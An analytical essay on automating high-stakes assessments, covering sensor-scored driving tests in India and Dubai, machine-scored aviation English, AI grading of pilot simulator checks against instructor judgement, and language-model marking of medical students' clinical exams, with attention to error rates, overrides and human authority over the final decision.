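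Legal scholars disagree about a general right to a human decision, which the GDPR already provides in a limited form. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, *A Right to a Better Decision*, Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) finds each possible justification for such a right inadequate and proposes a right to a better decision instead, whether a person or a machine makes it. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed both to make decisions accurate and to protect people's dignity, and would rather protect human agency by other legal means. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to replacing flawed human deciders with machines, arguing that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

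That reply is weaker for licensing than for, say, a prison sentence, because a regulator doesn't want an examiner to pass a pilot out of sympathy. Huq's proposal fits licensing better, since passengers care whether their pilot's grade was right, not who gave it. But showing that a machine decides better requires knowing the right answers, and for judgement and teamwork the only available answers come from examiners. People should therefore keep the decision where such skills make up a large part of the standard and a mistake could last for months or years. Elsewhere it may be enough for them to set the standard and hear appeals.

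### Tests that machines already decide

A computer can mark the written paper without a human decision, because people choose the questions and correct answers beforehand and the marking requires no judgement. In EU examinations for a pilot's licence, the pass mark is 75%, and a candidate with 74% fails however well they could have explained their wrong answers. Few people object, because the candidate can try again and a person still tests their flying.

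Driving tests show what happens when a machine takes over a practical test. They fall just short of being critical assessments because most candidates don't drive for a living, but a bad driver can kill people, and an authority has to decide who may drive. Computers score the off-road part of China's driving test, and India has also moved far towards computer scoring. Human testing in India was poor to begin with. Microsoft cites a survey by the SaveLIFE Foundation in which 59% of respondents had obtained a driving licence without taking a test.

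Microsoft Research India built HAMS (Harnessing AutoMobiles for Safety) on methods that Nambi and colleagues describe. The candidate drives alone with a smartphone on the windscreen. The phone's front camera tracks the driver's head and eyes, and the software works out the mirrors' positions from where the driver looks early in the drive. The rear camera tracks the car's path using a few printed markers around the track. The manoeuvres include reversing through an S-bend, parking in a marked box, and starting on a slope without rolling back more than 12 inches (about 30 cm).

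Nambi and colleagues aimed for a positioning error below 15 to 20 cm and achieved 20 cm. In principle, a car that rolled back 15 cm could register as 35 cm and fail. For mirror checks, the system's F1 score, which falls with both missed checks and false detections, was 91%. That is a good score, but a test contains several checks. If the phone caught each check 91% of the time, which is a rough reading of the score, it would catch all five of a careful driver's checks in only about 62% of tests. The rule for when missed checks fail a driver therefore matters about as much as the camera.

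HAMS went live at the transport office in Dehradun, in northern India, in July 2019. According to Microsoft's *HAMS*, the system had conducted more than 10,000 tests by February 2021, with 98% accuracy. It passed 54% of candidates, compared with more than 90% under manual testing. Microsoft takes the lower pass rate as a sign of thoroughness, which is probably right given how many licence holders had never taken a test, but a fault that failed good drivers would also lower the pass rate.

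The accuracy figure also combines wrong passes with wrong fails. An error rate of 2% in 10,000 tests means about 200 wrong results. If they were all wrong fails, about one in 23 of the people who failed should have passed. If they were all wrong passes, about one in 27 of the new drivers should not have a licence. Wrong passes are worse for other road users.

Other Indian tracks use sensors and fixed cameras. In Nellore, in the south-east, 2,234 of 5,888 candidates (38%) passed the two-wheeler test between January 2025 and January 2026. Only 150 of 3,544 passed the car test, or about 4%, although Deccan Chronicle's *High-Tech Driving Tests Leave Aspirants Stunned* (2026) gives 2.62%. "Sensors decide who passes or fails," the regional transport officer told the newspaper, and officials blamed the failures on poor preparation. They may be right, but a human examiner who failed 96% of candidates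 would surely be investigated.

A private firm opened a centre in Prayagraj in September 2026. The daily counts in Hindustan Times' *Driving tests go hi-tech with automated centre in Prayagraj* add up to 61 passes among 83 candidates in its first three days, or 73%. This is a very small sample, and candidates and tracks differ from place to place. Still, pass rates of 4%, 54% and 73% suggest that automation can make results consistent on one track without making them consistent across a country.

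The design of the test can affect the result as much as the driving does. In Tirupati, also in the south-east, candidates drive through eight sections with a radio tag that starts the evaluation. The Hans India's *Driving failures surge on automated driving test tracks* reports that a slow start counts as an error, and that candidates may make only two mistakes. They must wait seven days after a first fail and 15 after a second, so a wrong fail delays them by a week or two. The district transport officer says pass rates are rising as candidates adapt to the system. Presumably some have become better drivers and others have become better at the track. Language testers call a test's influence on what people learn "washback", and it can be harmful if the test leaves out something important.

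The closed track leaves out traffic. Autocar Professional's *Maruti Suzuki’s Automated Driving Test Track inaugurated at Lado Sarai, Delhi* quotes the car maker Maruti Suzuki, which set up Delhi's tracks, as saying that video analytics tests drivers there "with zero human intervention" within ten minutes. Such a test can't show how a candidate reacts to a child near the kerb. Dubai also uses AI to calculate results for its yard tests, which take place off the road. Khaleej Times' *Failed your driving test?* (2026) reports that the system locates the car to within two centimetres and lets learners replay their mistakes on a 3D map. That accuracy would settle most arguments about whether a car rolled back. Khaleej Times' *UAE driving tests* (2026) describes national rules, due in January 2027, under which a learner can fail automatically if an examiner has to speak or step in to prevent danger.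 Applying that rule requires an examiner.

### Automated tests of aviation English

Aviation English is a harder case, because the test is critical in the strict sense and developers have already automated it. In 1998, after several fatal accidents, ICAO's member states decided to address pilots' and controllers' English. One of the accidents killed 349 people, according to ICAO's *Guidance on the Harmonized Implementation of Language Proficiency Requirements and its Oversight* (2023). Raters grade six skills, including pronunciation, fluency and handling a conversation, on a scale from 1 to 6. The lowest grade is the final result, and anyone below Level 4 can't fly internationally.

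ICAO's manual recommends at least two trained raters for a licensing test, ideally a language expert and someone with operational experience, and a third if their scores differ. It doesn't exclude machine scoring, but a testing organisation that uses speech recognition to rate candidates should show, in plain language, that its ratings match human ones on every part of the scale. ICAO thinks such scoring may be particularly suitable for identifying people who need more training before they take the licensing test.

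The manual dates from 2010 but is still in use. According to *ELPAC and the ICAO Doc 9835 checklist*, which EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, reviewed in November 2026, ICAO's recognition service for English tests still applies the manual's checklist, including the items on two assessors and on new technology. EASA's *Where can guidelines be found for the provision of internal training* refers language testers to the same manual. EU rules let pilots demonstrate their English either to an assessor certified by the authority or to a testing body it has approved. The second route seems to leave room for a machine's score if the authority accepts it, though it is unclear from the manual whether software could count as one of the two raters.

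A computer both administers and scores the Versant Aviation English Test, and its scores had a high correlation with human ratings, 0.94 where 1 would be perfect. Correlation measures whether the two rank people in the same order, so software that gave everyone one level more than the human raters would have a perfect correlation and would pass every candidate the raters put at Level 3. A licensing authority needs to know how often the machine and the raters disagree about who reaches Level 4.

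A licensing authority also needs to know which raters the developers of an automated English test used for comparison, because a machine that matched the raters of a lenient test would be lenient too. Alderson (2008) concluded that authorities could have little confidence in the reliability and validity of several of the English tests then available for licensing. According to ICAO's 2023 guidance, test quality still varies markedly and there is no harmonised system for evaluating the tests. Straume (2025), in *Participation in ICAO Personnel Training and Licensing Panel (PTLP)*, reports an ICAO panel's finding that the same level on different tests doesn't necessarily mean the same English. ICAO (2026) reported in May 2026 that experts still saw variable testing and oversight as a safety concern.

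Two human raters are still the better choice for deciding the licence, because the standard includes clearing up a misunderstanding with another person, and a wrong result can last for years. Software could be more useful for comparing the tests. An authority could run the same scoring system on recordings from every approved testing body, and if one body kept awarding Level 4 to speech that earned Level 3 elsewhere, inspectors would know to examine that body.

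### Borderline cases

Suppose software orders extra training after a weak simulator session. If the pilot keeps flying in the meantime, the order is formative, and a mistake means one extra session. But if the airline takes the pilot off the roster until the training is complete, the order restricts permission to work and is therefore a critical assessment, even if the airline calls it support. Dubai's system can also pass test results to the learner's training programme. This is harmless in itself because it changes only what the learner practises next.

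Software that decides when a trainee is ready for the test resembles the screen that ICAO suggests for English. If it wrongly judges a trainee ready, it does little harm, since an examiner still tests them. Wrongly judging a trainee not ready is more serious, because the trainee doesn't get the licence and may have nothing to appeal against, as no examiner has seen them and nobody has recorded a fail. If the trainee has no other way to reach the test, "not ready" is effectively a fail. A school could let the software make recommendations, provided that a trainee who disagrees can fly with an instructor who has the authority to put them forward.

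A system that only flags a possible fail leaves the decision to a person, unless the pilot can't work while the flag is open. Reviewers who see only flagged cases never find a wrong pass, but a training department could fix this cheaply by adding some unflagged sessions at random, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. The American testing company ETS has described a similar arrangement in which AI does most of the scoring and human raters review a sample. TOEFL Resources, a blog about the company's English test, quotes the description but says it may not refer to that test. Reviewing a sample may be enough for university applicants, but for a pilot's licence it should only supplement a human decision on each candidate.

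The hardest case is a set of small formative scores that together determine whether a trainee stays on the course. For example, software might score 40 exercises during a course, and the school might drop anyone whose average is below 2.5 out of five. Each score is only practice, so nobody has decided whether the trainee should continue.

Averaging reduces random errors. If a single score is typically off by one grade in either direction, the average of 40 is typically off by only about 0.16. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that every score shares, and a longer record makes the wrong average look more reliable. If the software marks everything half a grade too low, a trainee who deserves 2.7 averages about 2.2 and has to leave.

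Choosing to average scores is also a decision about competence. ICAO doesn't average the six language skills, because a pilot with excellent vocabulary and unintelligible pronunciation isn't safe on the radio. If a school averaged its scores, strong manual flying could hide poor communication, while under ICAO's rule one weak area would be enough to fail. A person should therefore make the final decision with the individual scores in view. Halldale reports that the heads of training want a logbook of what the AI did and when, and think students should know how much weight the AI carries against the instructor's analysis. A trainee with that information could challenge the score for exercise 12, which is much easier than challenging an average. Trainees should also know from the first day whether practice counts towards their assessment, although those who know it does may stop practising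 what they do badly.

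## How flight instructors keep the decision

How much control an instructor keeps over the decision depends partly on when the AI gives its verdict. In evidence-based training, instructors grade at the end of a sequence called ORCA (observe, record, classify, assess). EASA's *EBT Manual* (2024), a collection of good practice that airlines don't have to follow, explains what the instructor does at each stage.

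### Nine grades for one pilot

In the simulator, the instructor mostly watches and writes short notes by hand about anything that went notably well or badly. After the session, usually before the debrief, the instructor analyses the notes without the pilots present, matching them to observable behaviours such as keeping to the intended flight path. Each behaviour belongs to one of nine competencies: procedures, knowledge, communication, manual flying, flying with automation, leadership and teamwork, problem solving, situation awareness, and workload management. The instructor makes the assessment in the debrief, asking the pilots for their own account and looking for the root cause of what happened, and assigns grades last.

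Ramsdale, Lintott and colleagues (2024), in *Standardised metrics and methods for instructor concordance assurance*, a guide that EASA commissioned, summarise the five-point scale like this:

| Grade | Outcome | How the pilot applied the competency | Relevant behaviours shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Safer, more effective and more efficient | In an exemplary way | Almost all, always |
| 4 | Safe | Effectively | Most, regularly |
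| 3 | Safe | Adequately | Many, regularly |
| 2 | Not unsafe | In a minimally acceptable way | Some, occasionally |
| 1 | Unsafe | Ineffectively | Few, rarely |

A grade of 3 is the company standard. A 2 can lead to extra training. A 1 means the pilot isn't competent and can't fly passengers until retraining fixes the problem.

One of EASA's examples shows how much judgement this takes. A busy crew selects the wrong altitude and doesn't notice. Later, one of the pilots realises that the altitude makes no sense for the route, and the crew call air traffic control and correct it before anything happens. Because they should have checked the clearance earlier, the instructor might give a 2, 3 or 4 for procedures, depending on the rest of the session. The same episode could support a 5 for situation awareness. Simulator data would show the wrong altitude and then the right one, but not the conversation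 that earned the 5.

The first officer with the engine failure works for an airline that is still moving to this system. During the transition, which EASA calls mixed EBT, the first part of the session still ends in a pass or fail for the proficiency check, judged against the old flight tolerances. The competency grades shape the training that follows. The heading deviation therefore matters both for the licence and as evidence about manual flying.

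### Measuring how far instructors disagree

EU rules require airlines that use evidence-based training to monitor concordance between their instructors, but let the airlines choose the statistics and thresholds. The two things to measure are agreement, which is whether instructors give the same grade as each other, and alignment, which is whether they give the grade the airline considers correct.

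Raw percentages flatter a group that hands out mostly one grade. Suppose two instructors watch the same 100 recorded flights, and each gives a 3 to 80 of them and a 4 to 20. They both give a 3 to 68 flights and both give a 4 to eight, so they agree on 76%. But two people who scattered their grades at random in those proportions would agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, one of the statistics that EASA suggests, measures how much of the gap between chance and perfect agreement the instructors have closed:

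κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, so these two instructors were only a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Airlines can also look for unusual graders in live data. Ramsdale and colleagues recommend calculating, for each instructor with at least 30 graded sessions, the share of pilots who received a given grade. The interquartile range is the gap between the lowest and highest shares among the middle half of instructors, and anyone more than one and a half times that gap below the lowest or above the highest is an outlier. If the middle half gave a 4 for procedures to between 65% and 80% of pilots, for example, the interquartile range would be 15 points and the lower limit 42.5%. In the paper's own example, the typical instructor gave a 4 to about 73% of pilots, and one gave it to about 34%.

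An instructor who gives low grades isn't necessarily too strict. EASA points out that some instructors get the pilots who need remedial training, or teach a harder programme, so the next step is to check how other instructors graded the same pilots. EASA's manual has nicknames for the grading patterns that remain after this check: the butcher grades too low, Santa Claus grades too high, the lazy instructor gives everyone a 3, and the crazy one gives too many 1s and 5s.

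Live data, though, rarely include the grades that decide whether someone keeps flying. At the airline in the guide's example, instructors gave captains a 3 or a 4 more than 99% of the time in every competency. For the rarer grades, airlines use a second method, where instructors grade the same recorded session, perhaps 40 minutes long, without knowing each other's marks. Five to ten experienced instructors set the correct grades beforehand.

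In one such exercise reported by Ramsdale and colleagues, the correct grade for procedures was a 2, and 46.4% of instructors gave it. Another 10.5% gave a 1, so about 43% saw nothing below standard. On communication, where the correct grade was a 1, 50.4% gave a 1 and nearly everyone else gave a 2. The guide presents this as reassuring because 97.3% saw a risk. That seems generous, since on communication alone the instructors split almost evenly over whether the pilot was competent to fly. The guide's target for that overall judgement is 95%.

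### What grading software has achieved

The best evidence on automatic grading concerns the first officer's exercise. *Pilot performance assessment using a hybrid expert system and machine learning* (Delisle, Lodi and colleagues, 2023) covers 4,454 simulated engine failures between V1 and V2, flown by 1,921 pilots and graded by 97 instructors from 2018 to 2020. Most of the team worked for the simulator maker CAE, and others were at Polytechnique Montréal. Instructors graded technical performance from 1 (a fail) to 4, with 3 for meeting expectations.

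The team first compared these grades with those of a conventional program, whose rules experts had written from airline procedures and regulators' tolerances. The two matched exactly in 70% of cases, while the instructor gave a higher grade in 26% and a lower one in 4%. Instructors may have been too lenient, or they may have allowed for things that the rules ignored. Agreement rose from 63% in late 2018 to 83% in late 2020. Either better rules or instructors growing used to the program could explain the rise, and the agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

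Then the team trained machine-learning models on the instructors' grades. After about 500 examples, one model matched instructors roughly 85% of the time, while the rules matched them about 60% of the time in the same comparison. This result is good, but less so than it sounds, because instructors had given a 3 to 638 of the 891 flights in a test sample, so a program that always answered "3" would have been right 72% of the time. If the model gave each grade about as often as the instructors did, its kappa would be around 0.67, which is better than chance and well above the kappa for the two instructors in the worked example.

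The rare grades are much harder to predict. A second model, a neural network, agreed with instructors on 73% of the sample, barely better than always answering "3". It recognised 22 of the 27 fails, but only 23 of the 153 weak passes and one of the 73 excellent flights. When the team retrained it to give rare grades more weight, it recognised 24 of the fails and 96 of the weak passes, but overall agreement fell to 38% because it misgraded most ordinary flights. It also failed ten pilots whom instructors had passed. A training department choosing between these two versions would be deciding how many wrong fails it will accept to avoid a wrong pass, and the vendor shouldn't make that choice alone.

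Two other details matter for instructors' authority. The software estimates when the exercise starts and ends, and about 95% of its estimates were within six seconds. However, a swing after an engine failure may last less than six seconds. The team also corrected for strict and lenient instructors by adjusting each one's grades towards the group average. This made the models more accurate at predicting the adjusted grades, but if an instructor's average is low because they teach struggling pilots, the correction would wrongly raise those pilots' grades.

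Delisle and colleagues want their system to inform the instructor during the session and show which flight parameters counted most. They acknowledge that it covers only technical skills and that simulator data may not reveal a root cause such as poor awareness or a bad decision.

Virtual instructors built on language models are at an earlier stage. The Lockheed Martin prototype scored 71% with its best model, but that score includes points for finding the standards as well as for grading the student against them. Sullivan and colleagues awarded 15 points for finding the right manual and up to four for each flight variable: one for selecting it, one each for its lower and upper limits, and one for correctly deciding whether the student had stayed within them. With ten variables, a system could score 82% even if it got every decision about the student wrong. The tests also used only two flights,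 a takeoff and a landing, which the team ran through each model 70 times.

An instructor would have to catch the system's errors. In one case, the documents gave an expected speed of up to 120 knots, but the system produced a limit of 65, which appeared nowhere in its sources. It confused climbing with descending. Newer models would probably make fewer of these errors, but the prototype also ignored wind, so it could not have allowed for the first officer's gust. The team had started collecting an expert pilot's assessments for comparison.

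Air traffic control is moving in the same direction. *ASTRA* (2026) describes a simulator for trainee controllers that scores their radio instructions using written rules and language models. Each score starts at 100 and loses a weighted penalty for every deviation, so the weights matter as much as the measurements. One stated aim is to rely less on instructors' subjective judgement. But the simulator also replays the trainee's voice alongside the aircraft's movements, so an instructor who doubts a score can hear the instruction and see its effect.

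### What authority takes in practice

An instructor first needs the raw evidence, which the replay supplies. For a heading deviation, this means the heading plot, the wind at the same moment, the control inputs and the cockpit audio. A list of the parameters that counted most is useful, but it only explains how the software reached its verdict, whereas the plot may show that the verdict is wrong.

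Instructors also need to be able to grade without the AI. The ORCA sequence helps because it already keeps analysis out of the simulator, and a tool that proposes grades during the flight would break it. Ramsdale and colleagues warn that software in the simulator can distract instructors, add to their workload and press them to label behaviours while they should be watching. They call the result "forcing concordance", in which agreement figures improve but instructors' judgement does not. A tool that opens only after the instructor has entered a grade avoids most of these problems and keeps the AI's proposal from influencing that grade. According to Halldale, the heads of training also worry about longer-term "cognitive erosion", in which instructors who always have a proposal in front of them lose the ability to grade without one. Grading some sessions with the software switched off would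 be a simple precaution.

Overriding the software must not count against the instructor. Concordance programmes make this hard because they exist to find people who grade differently, and some airlines give less weight to grades from instructors with poor concordance. If an airline treated the software's grade as the correct one, every override would make the instructor look less accurate. The simplest protection is to let experienced instructors set the standard, as the guide recommends, and keep the software out of it. Frequent overrides may still be a reason to review the instructor's grading, but they are also a reason to review the software.

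The same freedom has to cover proposed passes, so that an instructor can enter a fail against a screen full of good data.

The instructor's verdict and the AI's should both be recorded, as Astrom's grading tool already does. The pilots' federations ECA and IFALPA go further and want investigators to be able to reconstruct exactly what a system showed a person at any given time. That would help an instructor accused of ignoring a warning that never appeared.

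Finally, the heads of training want instructors to check AI-made material before students see it, including whether the questions are suitable and at the right difficulty. The invented 65-knot limit, for example, would have taught a student flying correctly at 70 knots to fly too slowly, and an instructor with the manual open could have found the mistake in about a minute.

### What the heads of training asked for

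EASA's proposed rules on trustworthy AI address much of what the heads of training asked for, though mostly through provisions for the end user. The table compares their requests with the proposal as Halldale and EASA describe it.

| Request | What the proposal provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of why the AI marked something wrong | Understandable, relevant explanations, before or after the decision as the case requires | Whether the trainee receives one |
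| Disclosure to trainees of whether AI evaluates them, by what criteria and with what weight | Notice to end users that they are dealing with AI | Notice to trainees who aren't end users |
| A logbook of what the AI did and when | Traceable records for oversight and investigations | Whether instructors and trainees may read them |
| Trainees' explicit consent before anyone passes their data to airlines or other schools | Rules on the quality and handling of data | Consent and the limits of sharing |
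| Grades free of factors unrelated to ability | Checks for bias during development, and data that represent real conditions | Whose grades count as unbiased |

The timing of explanations matters more for a check than the proposal's general wording suggests. An explanation before a decision lets an instructor intervene, while one afterwards mainly helps the pilot learn or appeal. A grading tool needs both. The first can be a plot with the tolerance marked, but the second has to make sense to a tired first officer who has just failed.

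The AI Act's duty to inform people covers part of the disclosure gap, but it doesn't extend to how much weight the AI's output had. That may be hard to report accurately, because an instructor who looked at the proposal for two seconds and agreed with it may not know whether it affected the decision.

Ramsdale and colleagues sensibly advise airlines to delete instructors' notes once the grades are in, since free text can contain sensitive remarks about the crew. But the AI Act will require the software's logs to be kept for at least six months. If a pilot complained in the fourth month about a grade where the instructor had overruled the software, the file would contain all of the software's evidence and almost nothing from the instructor. Airlines can fix this without keeping the notes by asking instructors to record a sentence or two of reasons whenever their grade differs from the software's.

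Engineering alone can do less about bias than about the other requests. A model trained on instructors' grades learns any prejudices in them, and checking for unequal results requires an independent estimate of how well each group flew. Ramsdale and colleagues tell training managers to consider racial, cultural, religious and gender bias when an instructor's grades look odd, and recommend including pilots from varied backgrounds in the recorded exercises. Those recordings could also help test software for bias. A pilot's appearance can't directly affect the score if the software reads only flight data, but software that analyses voices could give pilots lower scores for their accents.

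### Who owns a pilot's mistakes

Training a grading model takes data from many flights, and the pilots who flew them usually have no share in the product. ECA and IFALPA object to this, basing their position on flight data monitoring, in which airlines analyse recordings of real flights to find hazards. Pilots accept this monitoring on the understanding that the data stay confidential and are used only for safety, never for punishment or a commercial product. The federations want similar protection wherever AI learns from pilots' work, with specific consent given collectively, clear legal safeguards and periodic oversight.

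Collective consent has merit because a union can refuse an employer more easily than a single pilot can. It helps flight school students less because they have no union. The heads of training may have had these students in mind when they asked for individual consent.

The federations also want a legal agreement that pays professionals collectively for the continuing value of systems built on their data. Elsewhere in the paper, they say manufacturers must not use aggregated pilot data commercially at all. Taken literally, these demands conflict, because the ban would leave no commercial value to share. They probably mean that nobody should sell a product built on this data unless the pilots agree and are paid.

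An outright ban on pooling airlines' records would harm safety. In the CAE study's test sample, instructors had failed 27 of 891 pilots, and the guide's example airline had almost no low grades. One airline's records would include so few failures that a model trained on them could hardly learn to recognise one. Pooling records with the names removed is a reasonable compromise, though a small airline's captains may be easy to identify from a date and an aircraft type.

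The federations are strictest about biomonitoring, such as eye tracking, heart rate and brain activity. They accept it for support and safety if participation is voluntary and nobody uses it for surveillance, punishment or profit. Instructors have similar interests at stake because concordance programmes collect data about them. The guide advises managers not to tell instructors that the statistics show them to be biased, in case they overcorrect. This is hard to reconcile with its chapter on data protection, which tells organisations to be open with people about how they use personal data.

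### From the proposed fail to the signed result

At an airline that has arranged all this properly, preparation for the first officer's check could start long before the session. Training managers would choose the tolerance, decide how the software should treat wind, and test the software on sessions that several examiners have graded independently. At the briefing, the instructor would tell the first officer that software will analyse the flight and may propose a result, but that the instructor will decide.

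During the engine failure, the software records and displays nothing. The instructor watches and notes that a gust hit just after liftoff, the heading swung, the correction was smooth, and the calls were in the right order. After the session, with the pilots out of the room, the instructor sorts the notes and provisionally enters a pass for the exercise and a 3 for manual flying.

Now the software proposes a fail and first shows a plot of the heading outside the tolerance for a few seconds. The instructor compares the plot with the wind trace. If the swing began with the gust and the heading was returning as the gust passed, the examiner's duty to allow for turbulence supports a pass. If the heading drifted again after the wind had dropped, the instructor might have missed a real lapse while writing, and should be willing to change the result to a fail. The decision is still the instructor's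 when the software's evidence changes it.

The first officer then sees the plot in the debrief and explains what happened, perhaps that they noticed the swing late because they were reading an engine instrument. The instructor may lower the manual flying grade to a 2, which could bring extra training, and still pass the first officer on the check. The instructor hasn't signed yet because this explanation can affect the grade, though the grade isn't open to negotiation.

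The instructor overrides the software's fail with a pass and gives the reason in one sentence, noting that the pilot smoothly corrected for a gust after liftoff. The software stores its fail beside the pass but has no further effect on the result. The instructor signs the report as examiner and is responsible for it, and no manager has to approve the change. If the result had been a fail, the instructor would also have had to explain the right of appeal.

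A training manager later reviews the disagreement, along with some sessions in which the software and the instructor both gave a pass. If several examiners think the software marks pilots down too much in gusts, the airline reports it to the vendor. Under EASA's proposed ban on learning in service, the instructor's correction won't change the next pilot's proposed grade. The vendor has to test a new version and release it through a documented change. Until then, every instructor who sees a proposed fail on a windy takeoff needs to know about the fault.

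## Grading doctors and medical students with AI

In the simulator check, the instructor grades first and the software gives a second opinion. UT Southwestern, a medical school in Dallas, Texas, has used the opposite order since autumn 2023. A language model marks students' clinical examinations, and teachers then review some of the results. Whether that is safe depends on what the marks are for, because doctors go through several assessments before they can treat patients alone.

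### The judgements and who makes them

In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students go from room to room and in each one meet an actor playing a patient. They ask about symptoms, do a physical examination and often write a note afterwards. Graders mark each student's performance against a rubric, which lists what the student should have done and the points for each item.

In workplace assessment, a senior doctor is supposed to watch a trainee with real patients and record how it went, but often nobody watches. Brian Garibaldi, who directs a centre for bedside medicine at Northwestern University, told a 2025 conference that heads of training in internal medicine judge physical examination skills from indirect measures. He also said that trainees spend only about 13% of their time in direct contact with patients, according to *AI May Enhance Clinical Skills, Competence*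 (2026), from the American Board of Medical Specialties. An AI score based on a recording of the trainee at work might compare well with these indirect measures.

In an entrustment decision, a supervisor judges whether a trainee may do a particular task without someone standing by, such as taking a patient's history or handing a patient over to the next shift. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) lists 13 such tasks that graduates should be able to do on the first day of residency, the American name for specialty training. Certification comes at the end of residency and shows that a doctor has met the standard of a specialty such as surgery or radiology.

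| Judgement | Who decides in the United States | Who decides in the United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical examination at medical school | The school | The school, under the General Medical Council's (GMC) requirements |
| Workplace assessment | The supervising doctor | The supervising doctor |
| Entrustment | The supervisor for each task; the head of the programme at the end of training | The supervisor for each task; a yearly review panel for moving to the next stage |
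| Specialty certification | A specialty board, such as the American Board of Surgery | The GMC, on a royal college's recommendation |

American medical students used to take a national test of clinical skills, Step 2 CS, as part of licensing. Since the test ended in 2021, schools have carried more of the responsibility for assessing those skills, according to Jamieson Lab's *Reimagining OSCE Grading and Medical Education at UT Southwestern*. If a school wrongly passes a student on its own clinical skills exam (OSCE), there is now one fewer check to catch the mistake.

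Schools also differ in which parts of an exam count toward the result. At Yale, first-year students pass their OSCE by reaching set thresholds on the history and physical examination. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* explains that they must also hand in a note, but its quality doesn't affect the result. AI marking of those notes would therefore be purely formative, whereas at another school it could decide a grade.

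### Marking students in Dallas

UT Southwestern began by using AI to grade students' notes from simulated patient encounters. In *Rubrics to Prompts* (2024), Andrew Jamieson and colleagues reported that GPT-4, given the rubric but no marked examples, agreed with human graders up to 89.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.79. They estimated that it cut human grading work by 91%. A single session at the school's simulation centre can produce more than 2,000 patient encounters. Students used to wait weeks or months for their marks and now wait days.

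The software, called MAPLES, has since graded more than 7,000 encounters involving over 3,200 students, according to *About the Project*, a page by Jamieson Lab, the university group that built it. It can also work from transcripts, audio and video, and the school uses it for formative and summative assessment.

Jamieson Lab now reports a kappa of 0.83 between the software and expert raters, against 0.732 between human graders, and presents the software as more consistent than people. It may be, but the two figures aren't necessarily comparable. If several experts set the reference scores together, those scores would contain less random error than a single grader's, and any competent grader would match them more easily. Agreement on rubric items also doesn't show how often the software and faculty would disagree about who passes.

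Jamieson Lab has described several rules for deciding which results a person reviews. According to its project page, human review is mandatory for the roughly 20% of results with the lowest AI confidence. *SAIL 2026*, the lab's account of a conference poster, describes giving priority to lower-performing students and sending large disagreements between the AI and a human grader to faculty. In the lab's *MAPLES Walkthrough*, faculty review the scores before exporting any results. The rules may have changed as the system grew, or may apply to different examinations, but they catch different mistakes. Reviewing low scores finds students whom the software marked too harshly. Reviewing low-confidence results can also find undeserved passes, if the software tends to be unsure when it is wrong.

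The 91% figure also suggests that each review takes less than half as long as grading a result used to, if people review a fifth of the results and do 9% of the former work. The two figures may come from different years, though.

The review screen itself is good. Next to each score, it shows the teacher the AI's reason and the evidence the AI cites, along with the video, the transcript and the student's note. The teacher can change the score and record why, and the exported file keeps both versions. Flight instructors need a similar screen when they doubt a proposed fail.

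Human graders who watch only the clips AI selects may see less than they think, because they can't notice what the software left out. *Physical Examination Identification in Medical Education Videos* (Kang, Holcomb and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to find the physical examination in 500 recordings from UT Southwestern, each about 15 minutes long. It cut the footage to watch from 900 seconds to 175 on average and kept 99.8% of the examination, which is an excellent result. The few misses came mostly when something blocked the camera or the student talked the patient through a manoeuvre.

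UT Southwestern's *AI Innovations in Medical Education* (2026) describes splitting each of the AAMC's 13 tasks into three or four measurable sub-skills, which gives roughly 40 to 50 scores per student. These scores give a student far more feedback than a single grade, but they are less convincing as a basis for entrustment, because a student can take a good history, order sensible tests and still not call for help in time. UT Southwestern acknowledges that these methods still need to be validated. A $300,000 grant awarded in March 2026 is meant to extend MAPLES to five more University of Texas medical schools. Jamieson Lab's *Scaling AI-Based OSCE Assessment Across Six UT Medical Schools* lists that project as still in planning.

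### Lenient models and harsh ones

Studies elsewhere are less encouraging, and AI graders don't err in a consistent direction. Thomas, Szalacha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of ChatGPT Versus Human Proctors*, had ChatGPT-4 mark 127 notes that a family physician had already graded. The average marks were close, at 24.1 and 23.1 out of 28. But the physician gave honours to 81 notes and ChatGPT to 118, because ChatGPT's marks bunched together above the cutoff. It gave nearly everyone full marks for the treatment plan and accepted answers as vague as "panel for blood disorders". Its scores explained less than a tenth of the variation in the physician's. With only one physician, we can't tell how much of the gap was due to that physician's severity, but giving credit for vague answers is hard to defend.

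Newer models graded much more harshly than medical educators in a Japanese study. *Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators* (Hirosawa, Yokose and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with two educators on 40 transcripts of interviews by 20 junior doctors. On a scale from 1 to 6, the educators' agreed scores averaged 5.18, Gemini 3.0 Pro's 4.09 and GPT-5.2 Thinking's 3.68. The usual measure of agreement here is the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 when one rater's scores are almost no help in predicting another's. It was 0.04 between GPT-5.2 and the educators, and 0.22 between Gemini and the educators.

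The educators' scores were a shaky standard, though. Before conferring, the educators never gave a transcript the same overall score, and their intraclass correlation was 0.14. Gemini ranked the transcripts in a fairly similar order to theirs, so part of its disagreement was about how strictly to grade. A school could probably correct some of that by giving the model marked examples, which Hirosawa and colleagues deliberately left out. It would have to do this again whenever it changed models, because a pass mark that suited a lenient model could fail a large part of the class under a harsh one.

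Communication is particularly hard to score. In an earlier test at UT Southwestern, GPT-4 reached a kappa of 0.88, but the test covered a single question, whether the student had summarised the patient's medical history. *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews* (Geathers, 2025) tested models of the time on all 28 items of an interview rating scale. The models matched the human score exactly in only 27% to 44% of cases and came within one point in 67% to 87%.

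Several American medical schools are starting to use AI patients alongside human actors, and the AI also scores the student, according to the AAMC. A Beijing hospital tested such a system with 92 students, who interviewed a virtual patient by voice (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring*). A teacher and a language model each marked the interviews out of 100, and their marks differed by about three points on average. Because the teachers' marks all lay between 84 and 99, three points could move a student a long way up or down the class. The intraclass correlation between the teachers' and the model's marks was 0.51 overall and 0.29 for communication. The teachers also differed from one another, which accounted for about half of the unexplained variation in the communication marks.

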